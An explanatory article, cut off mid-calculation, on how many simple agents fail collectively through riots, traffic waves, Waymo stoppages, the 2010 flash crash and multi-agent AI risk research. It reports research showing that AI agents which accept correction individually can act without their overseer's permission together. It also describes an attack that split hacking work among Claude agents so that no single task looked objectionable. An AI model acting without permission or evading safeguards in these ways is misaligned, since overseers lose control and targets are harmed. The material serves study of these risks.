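# Collective failures of many simple agents, and why slow-building harm is harder to detect than sudden failure

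## What collective failure means, and how fast and slow failures differ

A collective failure is a harmful system-wide outcome that arises from how the system's members interact, and it can occur even when every member works as designed. Examples include traffic jams and market crashes. The subject draws on economics, engineering and the study of complex systems, and it matters more as companies place large numbers of automated systems, from trading programs to driverless taxis, in the same markets and streets. Some collective failures are obvious within minutes, while others build up over months or years in steps too small to stand out, and people learn of them only when a disaster follows.

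San Francisco had a simple collective failure on 20 December 2025. A power cut put out traffic lights across the city, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at the affected junctions. Fortune (2025) reported that some stopped in the middle, forcing other cars to swerve round them. Waymo temporarily suspended its service.

A slow failure looks different. A hypothetical factory has a cooling plant that can remove 100 units of heat. In the first year the machines give off 60 units on the hottest day, which leaves a margin of 40. Five departments share the plant, and each adds equipment that raises the load by one unit a year, half what the site's rules allow. After eight years the load on the hottest day is 100 and the margin is gone, but the cooling has never failed. In the ninth year the load reaches 105 and the cooling fails. No department broke a rule, and no department's yearly addition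 used more than a fortieth of the original margin.

### The basic terms

An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts by a rule, such as a driver, a trading program, a robotaxi, or a language model that can operate software tools. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, use the word about as broadly, for everything from a heating controller to the software of a self-driving car, as well as people and organisations. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, tend to keep it for more autonomous, goal-directed systems, though they acknowledge that the boundary is not always clear. The broad sense fits this subject better because agents following rules as simple as a thermostat's can fail collectively.

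A simple agent follows a rule that uses only local information and ignores the collective result. The agent itself can be intelligent. A robotaxi runs elaborate software, but some of the stopped cars in San Francisco were blocking other robotaxis, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school. Clearing such a blockage may require freeing particular cars first, which is hard if the driving software and the remote staff treat each car as independent. A car treated this way is a simple agent, and so is a department head in the factory who checks only the department's own allowance.

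Many agents can also fail together without interacting. More than 100 robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, China, in 2026, and police blamed a "system malfunction", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan* (2026). If one shared fault stopped every car, this was a correlated failure, in which many agents fail at once because they share a model, a signal or a rule. The police did not elaborate, so this remains unconfirmed. Whatever the cause, the obstruction that a hundred stationary cars create for everyone else is a collective effect.

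An outcome is emergent if it belongs to the whole system and not to any single agent. Darius and colleagues set a stricter test, under which it must be impossible to deduce or explain the behaviour of the whole from the behaviour of its individual components. That test would exclude the factory, where the collective result is a simple sum, and probably many traffic jams. The looser definition includes both, and usefully leaves open whether someone could have worked out the result beforehand.

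In a feedback loop, a system's output becomes part of its input. Suppose each round multiplies a disturbance by a factor *a*, so that after *n* rounds it is *aⁿ* times its original size. The disturbance dies away if *a* is below 1 and grows if *a* is above 1. If *a* is 1.5 and a round takes one minute, the disturbance grows tenfold in about six minutes. If *a* is 1.01 and a round takes one day, the same growth takes about 231 days. The same mechanism therefore produces sudden or slow failure, depending only on the strength of the loop and the length of a round.

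A baseline is the record of normal behaviour against which people judge a change, and drift is a gradual, sustained movement away from an earlier state. Whether people can see drift depends on the baseline they choose. If the factory's manager compares each summer with the one before, he or she sees the load rise by 8.3 per cent in the first year and by only 5.3 per cent in the eighth, so it seems to be settling down. Compared with the opening year, however, the eighth-year load is two-thirds higher and the margin is zero.

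### Three time courses

In a fast failure the harm departs abruptly from normal and is visible within seconds to hours. The San Francisco stoppage belongs here.

Slow-building harm can also keep growing without ever causing a sudden breakdown. Darius and colleagues give the example of social media, where ranking algorithms, the press and public opinion influence one another and polarisation keeps rising. Such harm still leaves evidence as it builds, because the people suffering from it could in principle be counted at any point.

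The factory differs in that it loses its safety margin slowly and then suffers a sudden disaster. This kind of failure is the hardest to foresee because it builds in small steps but happens fast. While the margin shrinks, nobody is hurt or complains, and the daily record looks normal because the daily results are normal. When the harm comes, it leaves little time to respond. The trigger also distracts from the lost margin, since people will blame the hot day even though the plant had survived hotter conditions relative to its load in every previous summer.

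The factory's failure was hard to foresee, but one meter on the total load would have been enough to warn the engineers, because they knew that the limit was 100. Foreseeing a failure is far harder when nobody knows where the limit is, or which of many slowly changing quantities has one. Scientists call such a limit a tipping point when crossing it moves the system abruptly into another state.

### Four moments that people confuse

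"They noticed too late" can mean several things, because a failure has at least four dates: when its cause begins, when the harm begins, when someone could first have measured the change, and when someone acts.

In the factory, the cause begins in the first year and the harm in the ninth. When the change becomes measurable depends on the instrument. If the meter is accurate to within five units, an unchanged load of 60 would give readings between 55 and 65. The first reading certain to be above that range comes in the third year, when the true load is 75. A warning is therefore available six years before any harm occurs, but the managers act only after the breakdown.

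Each gap needs a different remedy. Better instruments and statistics make a change measurable sooner, but they don't help if nobody looks at the readings, or if the person who looks has no authority to stop new equipment. Detection delay is the time from the start of a change to the alarm, so it doesn't include the time between the alarm and any action.

Harm and its measurement can also come in either order. A shrinking margin can be measured before any harm occurs. Slow-building harm such as polarisation may start almost as soon as its cause does, and the first solid measurement may come long afterwards.

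People can disagree about when even a fast failure began. One could date Waymo's San Francisco outage to the substation fire that set off the blackout, or to the years in which the fleet grew while relying on a procedure from its early deployment. Under that procedure, the cars sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to cross a dark junction, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). By the time of the blackout, the fleet had grown past 2,500 vehicles across several American cities.

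### How Hammond and colleagues sort the risks

Hammond and colleagues give the most detailed classification of failures among AI agents in a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation. They exclude any risk that would arise in much the same way with a single AI system. They first distinguish three failure modes, based on what the agents want and whether their cooperation is desirable.

Miscoordination occurs when agents have the same objective and still fail to achieve it together. For example, traffic works if everyone drives on the same side of the road, whether left or right, but not if drivers mix the two. In a small experiment in the report, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, on the American convention of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles, and another copy on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The untrained models failed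 to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulated scenes, while the specialised pair failed in 31 of 40. The models chose actions from written descriptions of the scenes, so the results illustrate a clash of conventions but are weak evidence about real vehicles.

In the report's broad sense, conflict occurs when agents with partly different objectives reach a result that could have been better for some without being worse for anyone, even if none of them is hostile. Fishing fleets that empty a lake are in conflict by this definition, and the factory departments probably are too. Collusion is harmful cooperation, for instance among sellers who ought to be competing.

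Beside these modes stand seven risk factors, which are conditions that make failures likelier largely regardless of what the agents want. Five of them need only a short account:

- Information asymmetries arise when some agents know what others do not. A buyer who cannot trust the seller's word may refuse a perfectly good used car.
- Selection pressures are the forces in training and in the market that keep some behaviours and discard others. Training that rewards an agent for beating its rivals may favour aggression or deceit.
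- Problems of commitment and trust cut both ways. Agents that cannot bind themselves lose gains they could have shared, while agents that can bind themselves are able to make credible threats.
- Emergent agency means that a group shows goals or abilities that its members lack.
- Multi-agent security concerns attacks that need several agents, such as using a number of individually safe models together to get round their safeguards.

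Network effects, the sixth factor, come from the pattern of connections between agents. A component can behave differently in a network than it did when tested alone, and its importance may be hard to guess. For example, the power line most likely to bring down a grid is not necessarily the largest or the most heavily loaded. Hammond and colleagues expect AI to make networks larger, because software is easy to copy, as well as faster and more densely connected. They describe three ways this can go wrong. Errors can spread and worsen as agents pass on information or instructions. The connections can shift, for example if AI systems come to prefer dealing with other AI systems, and a gradual shift can cause a sudden change in the whole network. Many agents can also run on a few similar models, so a flaw in one model appears in all of them at once.

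Destabilising dynamics, the seventh factor, concern what happens over time when agents adapt to one another. Hammond and colleagues treat the agents as a dynamical system, a set of quantities that change according to equations. Game theory often looks instead for an equilibrium, a state in which no agent has reason to change its behaviour, and asks whether that state is a good one. When agents follow fixed rules, the quantities that change are their actions and the state of their surroundings. When agents learn, their strategies change too, and the system may never settle. For example, a single agent using Q-learning, a standard method for learning the value of actions from rewards, will find the best policy under modest conditions, but several such agents with partly opposed interests can cycle indefinitely.

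Hammond and colleagues include feedback loops, chaos and phase transitions under this heading. In a chaotic system, a tiny difference at the start leads to a wholly different course. Chaos becomes the normal case in some mathematical models of learning agents as the number of agents grows, although Hammond and colleagues knew of no example in the leading AI systems of early 2025. In a phase transition, a small outside change, such as the arrival of a few new agents, abruptly changes the behaviour of the whole system. Phase transitions are the part of the classification most relevant to a slow loss of margin. They cite models in which a mostly slow system with a few fast elements makes dramatic jumps, but add that it is not always clear how closely such models match real events.

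That caution applies widely, because most research on these dynamics concerns small, abstract games with simple learning programs. The Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledged in *New Report*, its February 2025 announcement of the study, that most of the dynamics had not yet emerged. The stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan happened after that announcement.

The classification does not separate fast failures from slow ones, and the same factor can produce either. A faulty update to a shared model may affect every agent within minutes, while a slight bias that grows each time agents pass on a text may take years to matter.

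### Sudden catastrophe and slow erosion

In December 2025, Darius and colleagues at the Fraunhofer FOKUS institute in Berlin separated systemic risks with sudden catastrophic consequences, such as a mistake in an AI-run electricity grid that blacks out a country, from slow but large-scale erosion within society. They define systemic risks as events that seriously impair a system of people and technology, or threaten serious damage to a society's values, assets or goods.

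They also name seventeen risks in seven categories. One category, limit risks, covers patterns that appear only after a considerable time and then keep the system on a harmful course. The system's own dynamics reinforce that course and make it stable, though it may end in collapse. One example is a decline in quality when AI agents supply one another with training data. Another is herding, in which different agents converge on the same behaviour. Herding among trading programs could develop quickly, because they can go through a great many rounds of interaction in a minute, so the category seems to depend more on the number of rounds than on elapsed time.

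The study's fullest account of erosion is a scenario about welfare benefits. An AI agent working for a public authority wrongly marks an applicant as high-risk. Agents in other departments receive the mark and come to agree with it without checking the case, largely because they share training data and criteria. The applicant then faces more document requests and longer delays. People in the same position apply less often, the system interprets the drop in applications as a sign of falling need, and the authority cuts the budget slightly. Every agent has done something defensible by its own measure, and the official record shows an improvement while the people concerned are worse off. Citizens lose trust in the authority, and in the final stage they withdraw from the system or resist it.

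Nobody has observed this whole sequence. Darius and colleagues extrapolated it from real systems that did harm without a population of interacting AI agents. These include Australia's Robodebt scheme and SyRI, a Dutch risk-scoring system that the authorities used only in poor neighbourhoods. They call the analysis forward-looking and say that their choice of domains is neither comprehensive nor representative. Published experiments, mostly with simulated agents, support some of the other risks on their list. A scenario can show that a mechanism is coherent, but not how often it occurs or how many years it would take.

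## How reasonable individual rules produce a bad collective result

The agents' rules in the welfare scenario are vague, so nobody can check whether the outcome follows from them. Two older models, one of a crowd and one of a line of cars, have rules exact enough to work through by hand.

### A crowd with thresholds

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) asked how many people end up in a riot when each person's decision depends on how many others have already joined. A person's threshold is the number of others who must join before the benefits of rioting exceed the costs for that person, who then joins too. The costs fall as the riot grows because the police are less likely to catch any one rioter. Someone with a threshold of 0 will riot alone. These agents are simple because each looks only at the current count and ignores where the riot is heading.

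In Granovetter's example, 100 people in a square each have a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before they join. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the window still breaks, but nobody joins because everyone else needs to see at least two rioters. The average threshold has only risen from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as "solid citizens" watching a lone troublemaker.

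Let F(x) be the share of a crowd with a threshold of x or less, and let r(t) be the share rioting after t rounds. Then r(t+1) = F(r(t)), and the riot stops growing at the first level where F(r) = r. In the original crowd, one rioter leads to two and two lead to three, so the riot grows until everyone has joined. In the altered crowd, only one person has a threshold of 1 or less, so the riot stops at one person.

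The jump also occurs with less contrived thresholds. Granovetter took crowds whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25 and gradually increased the standard deviation, a measure of spread. The final number of rioters rose slowly to about six as the standard deviation reached roughly 12.2, then jumped to nearly 100 just beyond that point. Anyone watching such a crowd change slowly would see almost nothing happen and then a full riot, although the average threshold had stayed the same. He thought the cause would seem too slight for anyone to connect it with the effect.

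The full riot depends on the exact mix of thresholds, however. If each crowd is a random 100 people from a city where thresholds are evenly spread, 37 per cent of crowds contain nobody with a threshold of 0. Another 14 per cent contain one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1. Just over half of crowds therefore end with one rioter or none, and the chance that all 100 people join is under 3 per cent. Granovetter also simulated crowds in which friends counted for more than strangers. In most of the settings he tried, this cut the most common result in the original crowd from 100 rioters to one, while the altered crowd rarely produced more than five to ten.

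So nearly identical populations can have opposite outcomes, and an observer can't predict which to expect from an average. This doesn't mean that most populations are close to the point where a small difference reverses the outcome.

### A line of cars

People in the threshold model each make one decision. Drivers adjust all the time, and their trouble comes from delay. Bando and colleagues described this in the 1990s with the optimal-velocity model, which *Optimal separation between vehicles for maximum through a light signal* (2017) sets out for identical cars on a loop of road. Each driver follows one rule:

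dv/dt = a[V(h) − v]

- v is the car's speed and dv/dt its acceleration.
- h is the headway, the distance to the car in front.
- V(h) is the speed the driver thinks right at that headway. It rises with h and levels off at the highest speed the driver wants or the road allows.
- a is the driver's sensitivity (no longer the growth factor of a feedback loop). A driver takes roughly 1/a seconds to respond.

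The rule is sensible, and evenly spaced cars can all drive at the same speed for ever. Whether they do in practice depends on what happens to a small disturbance. The important quantity is V'(h), the slope of V, which is how much faster the driver wants to go for each extra metre of headway.

Suppose the car in front slows slightly. The gap shrinks and the follower's preferred speed falls at once, but the actual speed takes time to come down. The gap keeps shrinking in the meantime, so the follower must drop below the leader's speed to restore it. The next driver then faces a bigger drop in speed than the follower did. Small disturbances grow in this way when V'(h), the rate at which preferred speed changes with the gap h, exceeds a/2, where a is the rate at which drivers adjust to their preferred speed. *Traffic and Related Self-Driven Many-Particle Systems*, a review of traffic physics,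 credits this condition to Bando and colleagues (1995).

The a/2 comes from asking how strongly one car copies another. Let the leader's speed swing gently up and down with angular frequency ω, in radians per second. For small swings, the follower's speed swings G times as far, where

G² = a²V'² / [(aV' − ω²)² + a²ω²]

G is greater than 1 exactly when ω² is less than a(2V' − a). If V' is a/2 or less, every disturbance shrinks as it passes back. If V' is above a/2, slow enough swings grow at each car, and G is then the growth factor of a feedback loop, with each car as one round.

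Suppose, with invented values, that V' is 1 per second, so each driver wants to go 1 metre per second faster for each extra metre of distance. If a = 1, the limit a/2 is 0.5, which V' exceeds, so the line is unstable. The worst swing, which repeats about every nine seconds, grows by about 15 per cent at each car. A wobble of 1 km/h becomes about 4 km/h ten cars back and nearly 18 km/h twenty cars back, if the small-swing formula still holds at that size. If a = 2.5, the limit is 1.25, which is above V', so the line is stable. The same wobble then shrinks by about 6 per cent at each car, to roughly a quarter of its size after twenty cars. The two lines differ only in how quickly the drivers respond, which is over about 1 second in the first and 0.4 seconds in the second.

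The slope also depends on how crowded the road is. According to *On the Controversy around Daganzo's Requiem for and Aw-Rascle's Resurrection* (2008), traffic with realistic driving tends to be unstable at medium densities and stable at low and high ones, where speed changes little with distance. A few more cars can therefore make a stable road unstable, even if every driver follows the same rules as before. If traffic grows slightly each year, jams appear only after the road has lost its ability to absorb a disturbance.

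### Waves on a real track

In 2008 Sugiyama and colleagues published an experiment in Japan in which they asked the drivers of 22 cars to keep to a steady 30 km/h on a 230-metre circular track. The track had no junctions or obstacles, and the cars started evenly spaced. A jam formed anyway and travelled backwards round the circle.

Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, repeated this in the United States with 21 or 22 cars on a 260-metre circle, then tried to remove the waves by controlling a single car. Waves appeared in all three trials, after 79, 55 and 161 seconds. In one trial, a computer then controlled one car's speed while a person steered. The computer was programmed to hold a steady speed close to the traffic's average unless safety required a lower one. A gap opened when the car in front sped off and closed when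 that car braked, which let the controlled car keep its speed steady instead of passing the wave to the cars behind.

At the best setting, 7.5 metres per second, the spread of speeds across all the cars fell by 81 per cent and fuel use by 43 per cent. Hard braking dropped from 8.58 events per vehicle per kilometre to 0.12, and the number of cars passing each hour rose by 14 per cent. At 8 metres per second, the controlled car was set to go faster than the traffic, and a wave came back. In another trial, a trained driver told to keep to 14 and later 16 miles per hour followed much the same rule by hand and halved the spread of speeds. In the remaining trial, a different automatic controller did about as well, but slightly fewer cars passed each hour than before.

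These were single runs of roughly seven to ten minutes on a small circle. The experimenters also told the drivers to close any gap that opened, so that they wouldn't smooth out the waves themselves. The trials are good evidence that jams can form without any driver making a mistake, and that one car in about twenty can remove them. They are weaker evidence of how often jams form this way on a motorway, where drivers can choose their own gaps and change lanes.

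Researchers dispute whether the a/2 condition explains the human jams. Dufour, Nicolas and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-induced transition to stop-and-go waves in single-file traffic*, point out that the waves in ring experiments emerged after irregular delays of one to several minutes, whereas a disturbance that grew by a fixed proportion at each car should build up steadily from the start. They modelled smooth traffic that always recovers from a small disturbance, then added continual random driving errors. Above a certain level of error, the traffic switched abruptly to stop-and-go waves. That level fell as the number of cars rose, and once waves had formed, they persisted at error levels too low to have started them.

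Dufour and colleagues concede that observing traffic as a whole can't show which mechanism is at work, and they plan virtual-reality experiments that vary the factors separately. In experiments with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one in front, disturbances grow as the delay models predict, so the a/2 condition may suit automated cars better than human drivers. Neither explanation depends on a bad driver, but they suggest different remedies, since quicker reactions address delay while the other mechanism calls for fewer errors.

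### Why testing agents singly is not enough

Suppose an inspector asks each member of Granovetter's two crowds whether they would start a riot. In both crowds, 99 people say no and one says yes, yet one crowd produces 100 rioters and the other produces one.

A car with V' = 1 and a = 1 would also do well in a simple test behind a leader moving at constant speed. If it started at the wrong distance, it would settle at the right one within about ten seconds. But twenty such cars in a line would turn a small wobble into a large one.

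Testing agents individually can be useful to someone who understands how they interact. A complete list of thresholds is enough to predict the riot if everyone can see everyone else. An engineer could find the fault in the car with one follower, by making the leader's speed swing slowly and checking whether the follower's swings were larger, but would have to know beforehand that growth from car to car matters. Nobody has a comparably accurate equation for a population of language-model agents, so passing a set of individual tests doesn't show that the group is safe.

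Testing the whole group is better than testing its members separately, but one good result proves little. Granovetter considers a city where each gathering has a 10 per cent chance of becoming a large riot. A single gathering will probably stay peaceful, but the chance that ten in a row will do so is only 35 per cent. If Dufour and colleagues are right about traffic, a group can also recover from every small disturbance in a test and still fail under constant small errors.

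The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* states that many safety properties of individual agents do not carry over to the group. One of its cases is GTG-1002, a hacking operation that used Anthropic's language model Claude to divide its work into small tasks, which other Claude agents then carried out. Anyone checking a single task would have found little to object to. The attackers arranged this on purpose, so the case supports the general point but isn't evidence that groups go wrong by accident.

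### Accepting correction alone but not together

Corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people oversee it and switch it off, may not carry over from individual agents to a group. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that agents that would each accept correction alone can refuse it together.

The analysis starts from an earlier model with one agent, which can act, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. If the agent is unsure whether its action would do good, waiting is valuable because the person will probably approve a good action and block a bad one. The agent waits if its uncertainty is large enough compared with its confidence in the action and the person's tendency to make mistakes.

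An agent that would ask permission if it were alone may act without it when there is a second agent. In one example, two agents each run an advertising campaign under the same marketing manager, and each expects its own campaign to do well and the other's to lose money. If the other campaign is certain not to run, each agent prefers to ask the manager. Otherwise, asking gives the manager the chance to run only the other campaign. If both are waiting, the first agent can raise its expected payoff from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching without permission. The second then does better by launching too, because its expected payoff is 0.10 instead of 0.03. After that, neither gains if it alone goes back to waiting, even though both expected more when both were waiting.

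The result depends on how the effects of the actions combine. If the value of two actions together is the sum of their values, willingness to accept correction does carry over, for any number of agents. In the advertising example, the campaigns share a budget, so their values don't simply add up. Agrawal and colleagues show that even a small constant bonus for acting together can prevent this willingness from carrying over when agents are close to the limit. They also say the failure appears across many other ways of combining values, but leave the supporting plots to a longer version of the paper.

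The analysis rests on narrow assumptions. It mainly concerns two agents with one overseer, who knows the true value of each action but sometimes chooses badly. The agents have fixed beliefs, know each other's beliefs, decide at the same time and cannot communicate. The advertising agents are also barely corrigible, since each values waiting alone at 0.49 and acting alone at 0.48. The theorem refutes the idea that a system of corrigible agents must itself be corrigible. It does not show how often real AI agents would behave this way, and letting them communicate or act in turn could make the problem better or worse.

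### How agents fail together without interacting

Agents can also fail together when none of them affects another, as may have happened to the robotaxis in Wuhan. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 1 per cent chance of failing in any given hour. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more agents fail in the same hour is about one in 13 million. If all the agents run the same model and the same input triggers the fault, all 100 fail together about once every 100 hours. An average of one agent fails per hour in both cases, and each agent's own record looks the same.

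Agents with different designs can also act together if they respond to the same signal. Trading programs that track the same falling price may all sell at once, as many did in the American market crash of May 2010. A shared rule has a similar effect. During San Francisco's power cut, Waymo's procedure for dark junctions could lead many cars to contact remote staff at once, which may overwhelm a team sized for scattered requests.

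Even a modest correlation between agents' errors matters in a large population. If the errors have the same variance s² and any two have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error among n agents is s²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]. Adding agents shrinks only the second term. With a correlation of 0.1, the errors of 1,000 agents cancel out only about as well as those of ten independent ones. The same limit applies to monitors that average many noisy readings with correlated errors.

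Making agents more varied reduces this risk, but it isn't always safer. In Granovetter's crowds, where thresholds followed a bell curve, greater variety set off the riot because it supplied enough people with low thresholds to start it. If all 100 people had a threshold of exactly 25, a provocation that brought out 24 of them would spread no further, but one that brought out 25 would bring in the other 75 in the next round. Similar agents may therefore have fewer small failures and still be exposed to a rare total one.

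### Learning, and interaction that stabilises

The people in Granovetter's model and the drivers in Bando's never learn from experience. Real drivers who have sat in many stop-and-go waves may begin to leave a larger gap, much as the controlled car did, though the instructions to drivers on the American track ruled this out. Someone who has seen rioters arrested may wait for more people to join before taking part next time. Such learning would make both failures rarer than the models suggest, but it would not be certain to prevent them, because the behavior of several agents that learn at once may never stabilize. Agrawal and colleagues leave open what would happen if their agents could revise their beliefs by watching one another.

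Interaction can also reduce a disturbance. In the stable line of cars, each driver's speed varies less than that of the car ahead, so the twentieth car has a smoother journey than the first. In Granovetter's simulations, friendships usually stopped a riot that would have drawn in all 100 people if they had been strangers. Researchers tend to study models of this kind because the bad outcomes are surprising, so the number of published examples is a poor guide to how often interaction does harm.

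However, stability may depend on very few members of the group. On the American track, one driver's rule kept some twenty other cars moving smoothly, though the other drivers had not become any better at avoiding jams. When the experimenters switched off the automatic control 463 seconds into the first trial, the wave returned in less than two minutes, before the trial ended.

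## Failures seen at once: stalled robotaxis and the 2010 market crash

Failures on real streets and in real markets can become visible almost as fast as the returning wave on the American test track. The records of Waymo's stoppage in San Francisco and the American market crash of 6 May 2010 are detailed enough to follow both events step by step.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A Waymo car treats a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes it also asks remote staff for confirmation and waits for an answer. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) described a day when these waits stalled some of its cars. Some signals were already dark at noon, but the cars had no notable difficulty for several hours. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose well above their usual number,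 answers took longer, and some cars stood waiting at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m. and began parking the cars or calling them back to depots.

Most of the cars coped with the dark signals most of the time. Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. According to the filing, 829 cars were in the blackout area between noon and 11 p.m., and there were 1,593 stops, which the regulator defines as lasting at least two minutes with the car unable to proceed unaided. Successful crossings therefore outnumbered long stops by more than four to one, and an inspector who tested one car at one dark junction would probably have passed it. Waymo adds that some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion, and that over 96 per cent ended with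 the car driving on by itself.

The remaining stops caused harm. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, counted 63 cars that someone had to retrieve by hand. At least three cars obstructed emergency services. An ambulance lost 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. The authority also refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure seems to count stops, not cars.

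While confirmation requests were backed up, people also had to wait for customer support and for Waymo's first-responder hotline. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes a passenger whose car stopped a minute from his destination and who gave up on the support line after about three minutes. The city's emergency managers called the first-responder hotline 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

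This sequence of events comes largely from Waymo, an interested party. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company at first claimed the number of stops was confidential, and that its representative told the regulator in January that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in only a "small number of instances". Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's Department of Emergency Management, recalled trouble with the cars "almost immediately", just as the city went dark. Her account contradicts Waymo's report of quiet first hours if she meant the power cut, but agrees with it if she meant nightfall. City records can't settle the matter, since SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, told the regulator that they don't fully show how the cars affected emergency work.

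Outside experts mostly looked for the fault in how the company ran its fleet. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith speculates that a poor system for sorting requests could have caused longer delays than a staff shortage would explain. This fits the pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, because answering a car's request early doesn't help if another car is still blocking it.

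### How the queue grows

Suppose, using invented numbers, that remote staff can answer 70 requests a minute and 100 arrive each minute during a blackout. The backlog grows by 30 requests a minute, reaching 600 after 20 minutes. If staff answer in order of arrival, a request made at that point waits 600/70 minutes, or about 8.6. In general, with arrivals λ and capacity μ per minute, a request made t minutes into the surge waits (λ − μ)t/μ minutes.

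At a steady 69 requests a minute, no lasting queue would form. If arrivals fall to 50 a minute when the surge ends, the backlog shrinks by 20 a minute and takes another half hour to clear, so a 20-minute surge causes 50 minutes of delays. The staff answer 70 requests a minute throughout, and a supervisor who looked only at their output would see that they were working at full capacity but not how long the cars were waiting.

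Waiting cars can also create requests by blocking junctions and holding up other cars, which then ask for help. Suppose every 20 waiting requests provoke one more each minute. The backlog after 20 minutes is then about 1,030 instead of 600, and the wait is nearly 15 minutes. This kind of feedback loop turns a shortage into a breakdown. The example illustrates the mechanism rather than the actual scale, since the request numbers are far larger than Waymo's 829 cars could have produced and the capacity of 70 requests a minute is not based on the company's staffing.

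### July and November 2026

After the blackout, Waymo changed its system so that it can mark a region as having a power cut, and cars there don't need to send requests about dark signals. A Waymo manager explained this change to city supervisors at a hearing, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). The company also set up an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark signals.

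Neither change applied on 4 July 2026, when the traffic lights were working but Waymo robotaxis were stranded as crowds left a fireworks display at the Golden Gate Bridge. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) put the number in the dozens, one witness counted about 20, and Waymo said "several". Some ran out of battery in the jam, and clearing them took hours, according to Trock's *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (2026). At one junction, a line of robotaxis stood behind a disabled Waymo. A resident told the San Francisco Chronicle that human drivers further back slowly realised the line wasn't moving and overtook the cars one by one, according to SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026). Each robotaxi in the line may have only been waiting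 behind a stopped car, which is usually the right thing to do.

Many people nearby lost their phone signal that evening. Koopman pointed out that a car without a connection can't get help, and that even if the cars were connected, a few dozen remote assistants could not free 100 of them at once. Waymo blamed extreme congestion and has not confirmed that its cars lost contact or that requests piled up.

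The November stoppage was smaller, and nobody reported a backlog of requests this time. Heavy rain flooded streets on the 18th, and at least five Waymo cars got stuck, according to the mayor's count in Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). One passenger sat in a flooded junction for half an hour before staff remotely moved the car to the side. Waymo paused the service at about 11 a.m. and resumed it the next day. The company had recalled nearly 4,000 cars in May after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, as reported in Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026), and had then tightened the limits on driving in bad weather.

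In each of the three stoppages, an unusual condition affected many cars across an area at once, and some stayed stopped in a traffic lane until someone outside the car intervened. The stoppages had no documented cause in common, and the December repair addressed only one of the conditions, dark signals. Koopman says driverless cars generally stop and ask for help when unsure. A company that keeps this rule will need a separate plan for each event that can trigger this response in many cars at once.

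Waymo became quicker to suspend its service. In December, the cars ran for almost an hour after the requests surged. When the next big storm was expected to bring flooding, Waymo shut the service down beforehand, at 4 a.m. on 23 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

### The crash of 6 May 2010

The market crash was faster than the robotaxi stoppage, taking minutes rather than hours. Staff of the two American market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Most of the crash took place in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies and trades on an exchange run by CME Group in Chicago.

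Investors were already nervous that day about European government debt. At 2.32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a further fall. It used a simple program that sold at a rate equal to 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes. The company had sold as many contracts in a day once before, partly by hand and partly with programs that also took account of price and time, and that sale had taken more than five hours.

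The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms that use computers to buy and sell within fractions of a second and aim to hold very little at any time. By 2:41 p.m. they held about 3,300 contracts, and then they started selling too. With few other buyers left, they traded mostly with one another. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13 p.m., they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. The regulators' staff compared this to passing a hot potato.

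That trading raised the volume, and higher volume made the fund's program sell faster. A calculation with invented numbers shows the danger. Suppose other people trade 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands *m* times before it reaches someone who keeps it. Selling S contracts a minute then adds *m*S to the volume, and the selling rate settles where S = 0.09(10,000 + *m*S). Under this same rule, the program sells about 990 contracts a minute if each changes hands once, about 1,640 if each changes hands five times, and 9,000 if each changes hands ten times. Above eleven there is no steady rate, because each round of selling adds enough volume to trigger a larger one.

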